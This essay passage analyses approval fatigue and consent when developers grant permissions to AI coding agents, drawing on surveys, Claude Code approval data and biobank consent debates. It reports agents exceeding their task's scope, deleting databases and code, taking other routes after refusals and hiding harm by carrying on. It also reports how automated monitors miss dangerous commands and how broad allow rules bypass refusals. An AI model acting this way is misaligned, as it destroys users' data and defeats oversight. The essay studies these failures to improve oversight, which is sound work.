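Yan's participants were much more willing to allow a phone call than a public post, so they were clearly telling requests apart. Software developers say they do the same. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

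Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

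But 76.6% said that they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges on the machine, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). So these practitioners save their attention for the requests that seem to matter, which is a sensible way to deal with more requests than anyone can read.

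The survey relies on self-reports, and its respondents came through professional contacts and social media, so its percentages don't describe developers in general. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful. People may not notice their own habits, and few professionals like to admit that they approve things unread.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 203 developers, found a similar pattern. In the survey, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the overall figure was still 61%. Many of them closely check the code,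 which they will have to maintain, but not the commands the agent runs while producing it. Those commands can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

These developers did not always pay the closest attention where the risk was highest. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers suggest heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

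Three-quarters of practitioners say they look harder at dangerous requests, yet only about one tester in seven refused one. This may be partly because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. In Salerno's survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and Anthropic's testers worked in one. Some practitioners may also be less careful than they believe.

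Selective attention only works if a person can tell at a glance, from whatever stands out, that a request is dangerous. A quarter of Salerno's respondents said they focus on a request's command or title, and about a third check which file it names. If a request looks like the previous forty, they have no reason to slow down. Anthropic's planted command appeared in the same kind of box as everything else, so it may never have prompted many testers to look harder.

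By her fortieth yes, the developer may well still have a sincere policy of stopping at any command that deletes files or touches passwords. If so, approving a harmless command is a reasonable result of that policy, much like the vegetarian's refusal of meat. But when she approves a dangerous command, she goes against the policy with the same click, after the same glance.

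## What a high approval rate shows

In a log of the developer's session, a yes to a harmless command and a yes to a dangerous one look the same. But a company can easily count the yeses, and many writers take a high count as proof that people have stopped checking. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but said that such a high rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". Salerno and colleagues cite the 93% as a sign of approval fatigue.

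Anthropic doesn't explain why the approval rate rose from 93% to 97% in five months. Fatigue may have worsened, but the agent may also have improved, or different people may have been using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

### When nearly every request deserves a yes

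American lawyers have argued about the same kind of figure for years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may carry out secret surveillance, and it normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied eleven of the 33,900 requests it received, and critics called it a rubber stamp for approving 99.97% of them.

Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replies that a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of neglect. Applications take time to prepare, and losing embarrasses a lawyer in front of judges she will meet again, so agencies don't submit requests they expect to lose. The judges also often indicate how they will rule before an application is final. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters before the court changed in substance after it raised questions, and none of those changes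 would count as a refusal.

Clarke also points out that American courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. This comparison is less helpful because those judges might be rubber-stamping too, and Clarke accepts that objection as credible.

A coding agent loses very little when a request is refused, so Clarke's explanation doesn't carry over directly. But routine programming consists mostly of harmless steps. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API, and the model classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. This is only a rough guide to how rare harmful requests are, because whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

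Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, which is more than Claude Code users did. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all 10 harmful ones or none of them, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 100%. The approval rate would prove that the reviewer had approved harmful requests only if harmful requests outnumbered refusals. If 50 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the reviewer refused 30, for example, the reviewer must have approved at least 20 harmful ones.

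### Two reviewers with similar approval rates

The following example is a calculation, and no study has measured all of these quantities together. Two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and both refuse 3% of the harmless ones. They differ only in how many harmful requests they detect. One detects 13.6%, the rate for the human testers in Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, and the other detects 89%, the rate for the automated check in the same experiment. The fractions are averages.

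| | Detection rate 13.6% | Detection rate 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | 960.3 | 960.3 |
| Harmful requests approved, out of 10 | 8.64 | 1.1 |
| Overall approval rate | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| Harmful share of approved requests | 0.89% | 0.11% |

The two reviewers' approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. Before review, 1% of the requests were harmful. Of the requests the less careful reviewer approved, 0.89% are harmful, so an employer learns almost nothing from that reviewer's yes. The rate is only about 0.11% among the requests the other reviewer approved.

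### What a yes is worth

The difference between the two reviewers comes down to a ratio:

worth of a yes = chance of approving a harmful request ÷ chance of approving a harmless one

This ratio is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89, for the less careful reviewer and 0.11 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.11, for the other. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the odds that an approved request is harmful are the odds before review multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. They fall to 1 to 111 after a yes from the less careful reviewer and to 1 to 873 after a yes from the other.

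A ratio near 1 means the reviewer approves harmful and harmless requests about equally often, so a yes is almost no evidence that a request is harmless. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger that evidence is. The ratio doesn't depend directly on how common harmful requests are, so it is a fairer way than the approval rate to compare reviewers in different settings.

People who approved every action in Yan's simulated day allowed 40.3% of the overreach and 94.1% of the actions the task required. If overreach stands in for harm, the ratio of these two rates was about 0.43, so each yes more than halved the odds that an action was overreach. They approved about 73% of requests overall, because more than a third of the requests were overreach. If only one request in a hundred had been overreach, the same people answering the same way would have approved 93.6%, close to Anthropic's March figure.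 They would probably have missed more of the overreach, since people are worse at spotting rare things. Even so, a 93% approval rate could come from people who refuse more than half of the actions they should refuse.

A low approval rate doesn't prove care either. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several automated approvers for coding agents. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 38.9% of the commands in one set of tests, and at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks. Yet it stopped the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and its false-block rate on harmless versions of those tasks was also 8.8%. By those figures, it was as likely to approve a harmful command as a harmless counterpart (a ratio of 1), so its approval gave no evidence that a command was safe.

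### Skill and strictness

A reviewer can lower their approval rate by becoming stricter, without getting any better at telling good requests from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures strictness and this ability separately. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, sensitivity is the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence someone needs before making a decision. An approval rate reflects both without separating them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who are supposed to catch an AI system's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does something similar for people who receive advice from AI, by measuring separately how often they accept correct and incorrect advice.

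Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two steps. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, looks at every action, and a slower step that reasons about the action reviews only those the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones from real sessions. With both steps, the system approved more of both kinds, blocking only 0.4% of the harmless actions but missing 17% of the dangerous ones.

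A yes from the filter is stronger evidence that an action is safe, with a ratio of about 0.07 against 0.17 for the full system. But the full system is better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. Researchers often measure this sensitivity as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two approval rates after converting each to standard deviations on a bell curve. The filter's d′ is about 2.9 and the full system's is about 3.6. These numbers are rough because the sample included only 52 dangerous actions.

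Anthropic accepted approvals that are weaker evidence of safety because a tool that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use. A developer could likewise make her approvals stronger evidence by refusing everything she found slightly unfamiliar, but she would get much less done.

### Consent about harmless things

The ratio measures how strongly a yes indicates that a request is safe, which matters most to the employer and the customers who rely on the developer to check. It leaves out much of what consent is for. Suppose the developer's agent offers to rename all the files in her project. Nothing would break, but it is her project and she likes the old names. The calculation above would count her no as a false alarm, although consent is meant to give her the authority to make that choice.

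Yan therefore judges each action by whether the task required it and whether the person wanted the assistant to do it without asking. These standards can conflict, since someone who asked for a ride to the airport may still want to approve the payment first.

A yes can also authorise something without being evidence that it is safe. A homeowner who lets a neighbour cut down a tree gives permission even if she has no idea whether it will fall on the fence. A patient's yes doesn't show that an operation is safe, because she relies on the surgeon to judge that. And when the developer tells her agent to delete an old database, she authorises the command even though it is destructive.

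Anthropic's automated check handles this difference poorly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

One could adapt the ratio to consent by replacing "harmful" with "unwanted", meaning anything the person would refuse if she understood it. A ratio near 1 would then mean that her yes did not indicate what she wanted. This version is harder to measure, because researchers can agree that wiping a database is dangerous but have to ask her what she wants.

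### Measuring whether anyone is checking

The most direct way to test approvals is to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure how often people refuse them. If researchers also count refusals of harmless requests, they can work out how strongly an approval indicates that a request is safe. That count is missing for Anthropic's testers, so the 3% in the worked example is a guess based on how often all Claude Code users refuse. If the testers refused 13.6% of harmless and harmful requests alike, their approval was no evidence that a request was safe.

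*Unwarranted Warrants?*, a Harvard Law Review article, analyses 33,465 search warrant applications that police in Utah submitted electronically between 2017 and 2020. Judges eventually approved more than 98% of them, which by itself could reflect careful police work. But the computer system also recorded when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided. The median time between the two was three minutes, and judges finished one in ten within a minute. After allowing for the length and complexity of the documents, the article concludes that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

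The time someone takes to approve a request is better evidence of neglect than of care. A judge can't read ten pages in a minute, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Approval time is also poor evidence for short requests, since a developer can read `npm test` in under a second.

The Utah study used two further checks that would also suit software. It compared judges in the same district and found that some were fifteen or twenty percentage points more likely to approve applications than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long. Differences that large suggest that the outcome depends partly on who reviews the application, though they also suggest that not every judge approves everything automatically. The researchers also read a random sample of the applications and found that judges had approved some that were unconstitutionally vague or contained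 important errors. An employer could similarly reread a sample of the commands its developers have approved.

Another test is whether people's answers match what they said they wanted beforehand. In Yan's experiment, outcomes matched people's earlier preferences 75.2% of the time when they approved every action, and 74.1% when a model screened the actions first. People who wrote their own rules did not reliably differ from the screened group. A habitual yes can pass this test because it can still express what someone wants, as the vegetarian's habitual no to meat does.

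Counting answers to prompts also misses supervision that happens outside those prompts. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently changed how they supervised it, although an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

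### Why people refuse more plans

The same users who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because plans come up less often than prompts, are in ordinary language and concern the developer's own aims. Some rejections may also express objections to a plan that are hard to convey by refusing a single command. Salerno and colleagues note that agents often look for another route after a refusal, and want tools to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

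Plans might simply be worse than commands, however, because a plan combines many decisions and one bad decision is enough reason to reject it. Suppose a developer objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they appear in a prompt or a plan, and her objections are independent of one another. She would then reject about 39% of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she examined plans no more carefully than prompts. Real plans vary in length and their steps are hardly independent, but the gap between 3% and 39% needn't reflect any difference in attention.

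People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different solution. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35% of cases) is to let the user choose between approaches. None of the options in such a choice is harmful, so a developer who rejects one may just be exercising her right to decide.

Researchers could test whether people examine plans more closely by planting a serious flaw in some plans and leaving otherwise identical ones unchanged. If people rejected 39% of both the flawed and the unflawed plans, their approval of a plan would be as uninformative as TS-Guard's approval of a command.

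## What "always allow" authorises

A developer who is tired of clicking through prompts can select "Yes, and don't ask again", which gives standing permission for a whole class of future actions. The agent then runs those commands without asking, so she gives no further answers that could be measured. Whether she has consented to them depends on what her original yes authorised.

### One decision, or none

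A man going away for a month gives his neighbour a key so that she can feed his cat without phoning every morning to ask whether she may come in. He has thought about who she is and what she will do there, and his one decision covers all thirty visits. A standing permission like this can reflect more judgement than a long run of separate yeses, because he gave the whole arrangement his full attention.

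"Always allow" can also be a way of giving up. On this reading, a developer who selects "don't ask again" has decided nothing about future commands and has only stopped the prompts. This is plausible because the option appears in the middle of her work, in the box she wants to dismiss, and is most tempting to someone who has stopped reading. If she chooses it carelessly, she may authorise thousands of commands instead of one.

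A user's settings file looks the same whether she thought about an "always allow" rule or approved it out of habit. What the rule covers is probably a better guide to her consent than her mood when she made it, since someone who had thought about a class of commands would tend to pick one she could describe.

### The rules people write

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which run whatever code the agent gives them, and Anthropic regards such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command. It also reports that 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that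 skips permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows practically anything. If they are shares of rule writers, a little under a quarter of all users wrote such a rule. The 62% is harder to interpret because it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for something harmless, like listing the files in a folder.

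These users behaved very differently from the people in Yan's experiment, who mostly chose "ask me first" when they wrote rules for an assistant. Much of the difference may be because Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent with no permission prompts.) In 158 of the reports someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. The paper traces 105 of the 290 reports partly to how users reviewed the agent's requests. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision; some reports fall into both groups. One user of Cursor,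 a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports out of 290, about 28%, may be only weak evidence against running without prompts. If about a quarter of all sessions ran that way, as in Claude Code, prompts might have made hardly any difference. That comparison is very rough, since the reports cover 13 products over two years and people report only some of what goes wrong. The study is good evidence of how standing permissions fail, but not of how often. The 31 uninformative prompts also suggest that asking each time would not have prevented all of the harm.

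### Every Python program

Suppose the developer moves to a Python project. Her agent runs the tests after every change with the command `python -m pytest`, and by mid-afternoon she has approved thirty test runs. She then adds a rule to her settings, `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any command that starts with "python" without asking her.

She meant to stop being asked about tests. She could also foresee that the agent would write small programs of its own to look inside a data file or rename a batch of images, because anyone who has used a coding agent for a week knows that it does this. But she permitted even more, since a Python program can do almost anything she could do on her own machine unless something else restricts it.

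| What the agent runs | Did she mean to allow it? | Could she have foreseen it? | Does her rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A short program that prints the dates in a file | No, but she wouldn't mind | Yes | Yes |
| A program that empties a database to get a clean start | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| An unfamiliar package's installer, which copies her passwords | No | Only if she knows what installers can do | Yes |

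In the last case, the agent need not be malicious. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install a package. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. Her rule can also undo her other refusals. If she has forbidden `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them from a Python program.

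If consent is an outward act, she has consented to all four, since she wrote the rule and any programmer knows what it allows. If she consents to whatever she doesn't oppose, she has consented to the test suite and the dates. Llewellyn's blanket assent would give much the same result, though the database is arguably a harder case.

She could have stopped the thirty prompts by allowing only `python -m pytest`. People presumably write the wider rule because it also spares them the next kind of prompt. But even the narrow rule permits more than it seems to, because the agent can edit the tests and could put any instruction into a test file before running it. She has a chance to notice this if she still approves edits one by one. If she has permanently allowed edits too, the two permissions, which each look modest, together let the agent run any code without asking her.

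### The same problem in biobanks

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about consent given before anyone knows what it will be used for. A biobank may take a blood sample today for studies that nobody has designed yet. The biobank could ask the donor again before each study, which is called specific consent. Neil Manson's *The biobank consent debate* summarises the objections that this takes researchers time and money, and that donors become harder to reach as the years pass.

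The main alternative is broad consent, in which the donor agrees once to future research of a described kind. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains that an ethics committee usually checks that each new use falls within what participants agreed to. American rules for federally supported research have allowed broad consent since 2018. Some writers distinguish it from general consent, which has no restrictions. Hofmann (2024), in *From consent to authorization*, says general consent is open, flexible and takes little work, but doesn't qualify as informed consent.

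Manson argues that broad consent can be informed even when the donor knows nothing about the particular studies. In his view, donors can give informed consent to a class of actions if researchers tell them truthfully what kinds of use and what kinds of user it includes. If he is right, a standing permission isn't defective just because it is general.

Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, propose "meta consent", in which people state in advance how they want to consent to future uses of their data. A donor might give blanket consent for publicly funded research in her own country, ask researchers to check with her before using her genetic data, and refuse all commercial use. She can change these choices throughout her life. However, as *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* points out, someone who asks for no further contact may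 miss research she would have liked to join.

In a survey reported in *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*, 69.8% of respondents preferred to consent to a broad range of research questions and 30.2% preferred to know the specific question first, so any single system would disappoint many people.

Manson accepts that meta-consent wrongs nobody, but he denies that biobanks have any duty to offer it. Much of his case is about the burden on biobanks, which would need systems for asking everyone again, because any donor might change her mind, and would have to keep track of each person's choices. If 30,000 donors had opted for specific consent, the use of each sample would depend on its donor bothering to click. He adds that a system of rules has to balance many people's interests, and compares meta-consent to settling a debate about taxation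 by letting everyone pick their own tax regime.

He answers the argument from autonomy by imagining a friend who wants to borrow his camera for a long holiday. He may lend it to the friend alone, for a fixed time, and on condition that the friend calls before using it in the rain. The friend would wrong him by taking the camera and ignoring those terms, but not by warning him in advance that calling will be impossible, since he can then refuse to lend it. A biobank may likewise offer one form of consent and leave people free to decline.

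Ploug and Holm reply, in a paper also called *The biobank consent debate*, that Manson's account of the costs is incomplete and that his analogy misrepresents how biobank research works. They have also argued that broad consent tends to expire. In *The case against meta-consent*, Manson (2020) answers that they have not engaged with his arguments, and that the point about expiry counts against their own position because they would still let donors choose broad consent.

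Manson seems right that a take-it-or-leave-it offer needn't wrong anyone, at least where people can easily refuse. A developer may be less free to refuse than a donor, because her employer may require her to use the agent. His worries about administration carry less weight in software, where a settings file can easily record everyone's choices. Coding agents already offer something like meta-consent, since a user can allow some commands, refuse others and ask to see the rest. Most of the burden falls on the user, who has to think of the right categories. Yan's participants did not do this especially well, since they blocked less overreach when they wrote their own rules.

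### What makes it more than a surrender

The biobank debate suggests four things to look for in a standing permission: a real boundary, uses the person could foresee, an easy way to withdraw, and some reminder that the permission exists. The Python rule does badly on most of them.

Always allowing "python" limits which tool the agent can use, but not what it can use the tool for. It is like a biobank seeking consent to "anything involving a microscope". Limits on what a command can affect work better than limits on its name. If the agent can't reach beyond the project folder or use the network, a program that steals passwords may still run, but it can't find passwords outside the project or send any away. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that takes this approach. Its rules apply to files and folders, whichever command tries to reach them, and it asks the user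 when a program tries to read something sensitive that no rule covers.

Broad consent also relies on a committee to compare each new use with the original permission. Anthropic gives its automated check a similar role in Claude Code's auto mode. This mode suspends rules as broad as the Python one, so that the commands they cover go through the check, and restores the rules when the user switches to another mode. Overriding her written rule may look disrespectful, but she loses very little if she only wanted to run her tests, and she can change modes if she wanted more.

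Whether she can foresee the uses depends partly on what she knows and partly on what the software tells her. Many developers could work out that a Python program can delete files, but nothing in the rule prompts them to think of it. When she saves the rule, the software could warn her in one sentence that the agent will be able to delete files and use the network without asking. That would meet Manson's requirement that people know the kinds of use they are agreeing to, if she reads the warning.

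She can withdraw the permission in a few seconds by deleting a line, but she has to remember that the line is there. One of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe the result as scope creep, in which each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and nothing systematically narrows it again. They trace a July 2025 incident, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, to settings that gave it access to live systems during a development task. Withdrawal also affects only future actions, so it doesn't restore deleted files or make a leaked password secret again.

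Reminders matter because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. Critics of broad consent object that donors' values can shift over the years. The developer's values may be steady, but a rule she wrote for a toy project in March could still apply in October, when the same folder holds customers' records. In the biobank literature, the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason proposed that donors give a written authorisation, receive regular information about the research, and be able to withdraw at any time. Hofmann defends this idea and a later version that also requires a plan for handling breaches of the terms. He thinks "authorisation" is a more honest word than "consent" because it doesn't imply that the standards of informed consent have been met. The term would also suit "always allow".

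A monthly summary of what the agent had done under each rule might serve as her reminder. She might also ignore it, although a rare notice is more likely to be read than a frequent one. The students in Vance's app store were more likely to refuse risky apps after a day without warnings. An expiry date is more reliable, because the permission ends if she does nothing. According to Salerno and colleagues, Codex and GitHub's Copilot already let users choose between approving something once and approving it for a session or longer.

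The developer could therefore allow only the test command, limit it to the project folder and have the permission expire at the end of the day. She would see no more prompts about tests than under the Python rule, and she could say what she had agreed to. This approval is much easier to regard as a decision about a class of actions.

Software shouldn't make that decision for her based on thirty yeses. Salerno and colleagues warn that such approvals may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

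### Watching instead of approving

Defenders of standing permissions can reply that people who stop approving each step often watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Similarly, a dental patient agrees to a filling once and raises a hand if they want the dentist to stop. The dentist doesn't need a new yes each time the drill starts, because the patient can still end the procedure. Anthropic takes this view of its own users, arguing that they can oversee an agent without approving every action as long as they are in a position to intervene.

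Developers describe working like this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often.

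That pattern is weaker support than it looks. New users can stop an unwanted action by refusing a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions by experienced users may only replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets Anthropic's figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People also interrupt for reasons other than danger. By Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. So people do use interruptions to steer the work, but there is less evidence that they use them to veto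 dangerous actions.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept a log of the agent's actions or audited them. These are self-reports from a single survey, but they don't suggest that developers have replaced careful approval with watching or other precautions.

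A dental patient who feels the drill has time to raise a hand, but a program can empty a database before anyone can interrupt it. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers could tell, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome were partly or fully unrecoverable. The agent may not help users notice the harm. In 68% of the cases where the reports described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

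Watching an agent also requires someone to be there. In Salerno's survey, 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and at least some of this group also said they interrupt it. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro has research agents work through the night and return finished changes by morning. An engineer who is asleep can't stop them, so she must have given any authorisation the evening before. Running several agents at once causes a similar problem. One of Salerno's interviewees said you can't really tell what the subordinate agents are doing.

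YoloFS offers a partial answer. It holds the agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, so she can review a night's work first. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Holding back file changes can't undo reading a password or sending an email, so the system asks before a program reads sensitive files. Saving the changes for review also leaves the user with one large approval request in the morning. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large changes across many files difficult to review, so she might approve them without checking as well.

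### Inside the permission, outside the task

The neighbour with the key may come in whenever she likes to feed the cat. If she holds a party in the flat, she hasn't broken in, and the man can complain about the party but not about her using the key without asking. His permission saved her from having to ask each time, but his reason for giving it still limits what she may do there.

Agents often do more than they were asked to do. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and altered the project's introductory document. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 of the 290 reports to an agent that understood the task but went beyond its scope. In one, someone asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and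 it deleted all of the project's code.

The developer's Python rule therefore settles only whether the agent must ask before it runs a Python program, while what it may use those programs to do depends on her instruction to repair the tests. If the agent empties a database to get a clean start, the rule explains why no prompt appeared. It doesn't justify the deletion, because permission to run Python without asking doesn't make everything the agent does with Python part of the job.

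Refusals raise the same difficulty. Another of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by some other route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A refusal could mean "you may not run this command" or "do not do this by any means", and the usual No button doesn't distinguish between them. A standing yes needs the same distinction, because software can easily match a command against a rule, but judging whether the command serves the task takes a person or model that knows what the developer asked for. Even that may not be enough when the request was vague. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause and check when their instructions were ambiguous.

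## Whether consent empties before machines become highly persuasive

When an agent pauses to check an ambiguous instruction, the pause helps only if the developer thinks before she answers. Much of the worry about AI and human judgement concerns a different danger, a machine so good at arguing that it could talk her into anything. Some people imagine a persuasion threshold, a level of skill beyond which a system could win agreement whatever the merits. But there is a simple argument that consent can fail well short of any such level:

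1. A yes has authority because the person has judged that what she is permitting is acceptable.
2. A large volume of routine requests can stop people from judging, even if nobody tries to persuade them.
3. So consent can fail when whoever is asking has no skill in argument.

The conclusion follows if the two premises are true, but people can reasonably doubt both.

### Does a yes need judgement behind it?

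Ploug and Holm would say that routine empties consent before machines become highly persuasive, since they think asking protects people by making them reflect. Anyone who thinks consent is the outward act of agreeing will disagree. Contract law generally holds people to forms they didn't read, but it can release them from agreements they made under pressure or because of a lie. On that view, a routine yes still counts as consent, and the danger begins when a persuader turns to manipulation.

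The argument is stronger for approvals meant as checks. When an employer relies on the developer to catch bad commands, a yes given without judgement is useless to the employer, whichever theory of consent is correct.

### Does volume remove the judgement?

Click-through agreements and cookie banners are the obvious evidence that consent can become empty without highly persuasive machines. They are fixed text that can't answer an objection, and people routinely accept them unread. Years before chatbots could argue, only about one software buyer in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

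However, many of those buyers had probably never read such terms, so it is misleading to say that volume emptied their consent. A banner's design can also change what people click without any argument. Utz and colleagues tested a banner whose only button was Accept, and highlighting the button raised the share of phone users who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8%, and of computer users from 21.1% to 26.9%. Banners are therefore good evidence that a requester can get an empty yes without skill in argument, but weaker evidence that repetition alone empties consent.

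Anthropic's planted-command experiment gives cleaner evidence. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, although the screen showed no argument for them. Even a perfectly persuasive agent could therefore have added at most 13.6 percentage points in that setting, and only about 5 among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. But testers did nearly as badly early in their sessions, so if routine was to blame, most of the habit had formed before that day.

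Persuasion can gain much more where people still refuse a lot. In Yan's simulated day, people who had to approve each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. If a persuasive agent could reverse half of all refusals, it would gain about 7 percentage points with Anthropic's testers and about 30 with Yan's participants. Persuasion adds least where routine has already eliminated most refusals, because few are left to reverse.

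This calculation covers only answers to prompts that appear anyway. A persuasive agent might also talk the developer into switching off a safeguard, which nobody in Anthropic's experiment was asked to do.

### How persuasive machines are now

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

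The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
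| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from speed. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

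People were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Someone who has just heard dozens of claims may therefore feel well informed and still fail the information condition for consent.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the comparison group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

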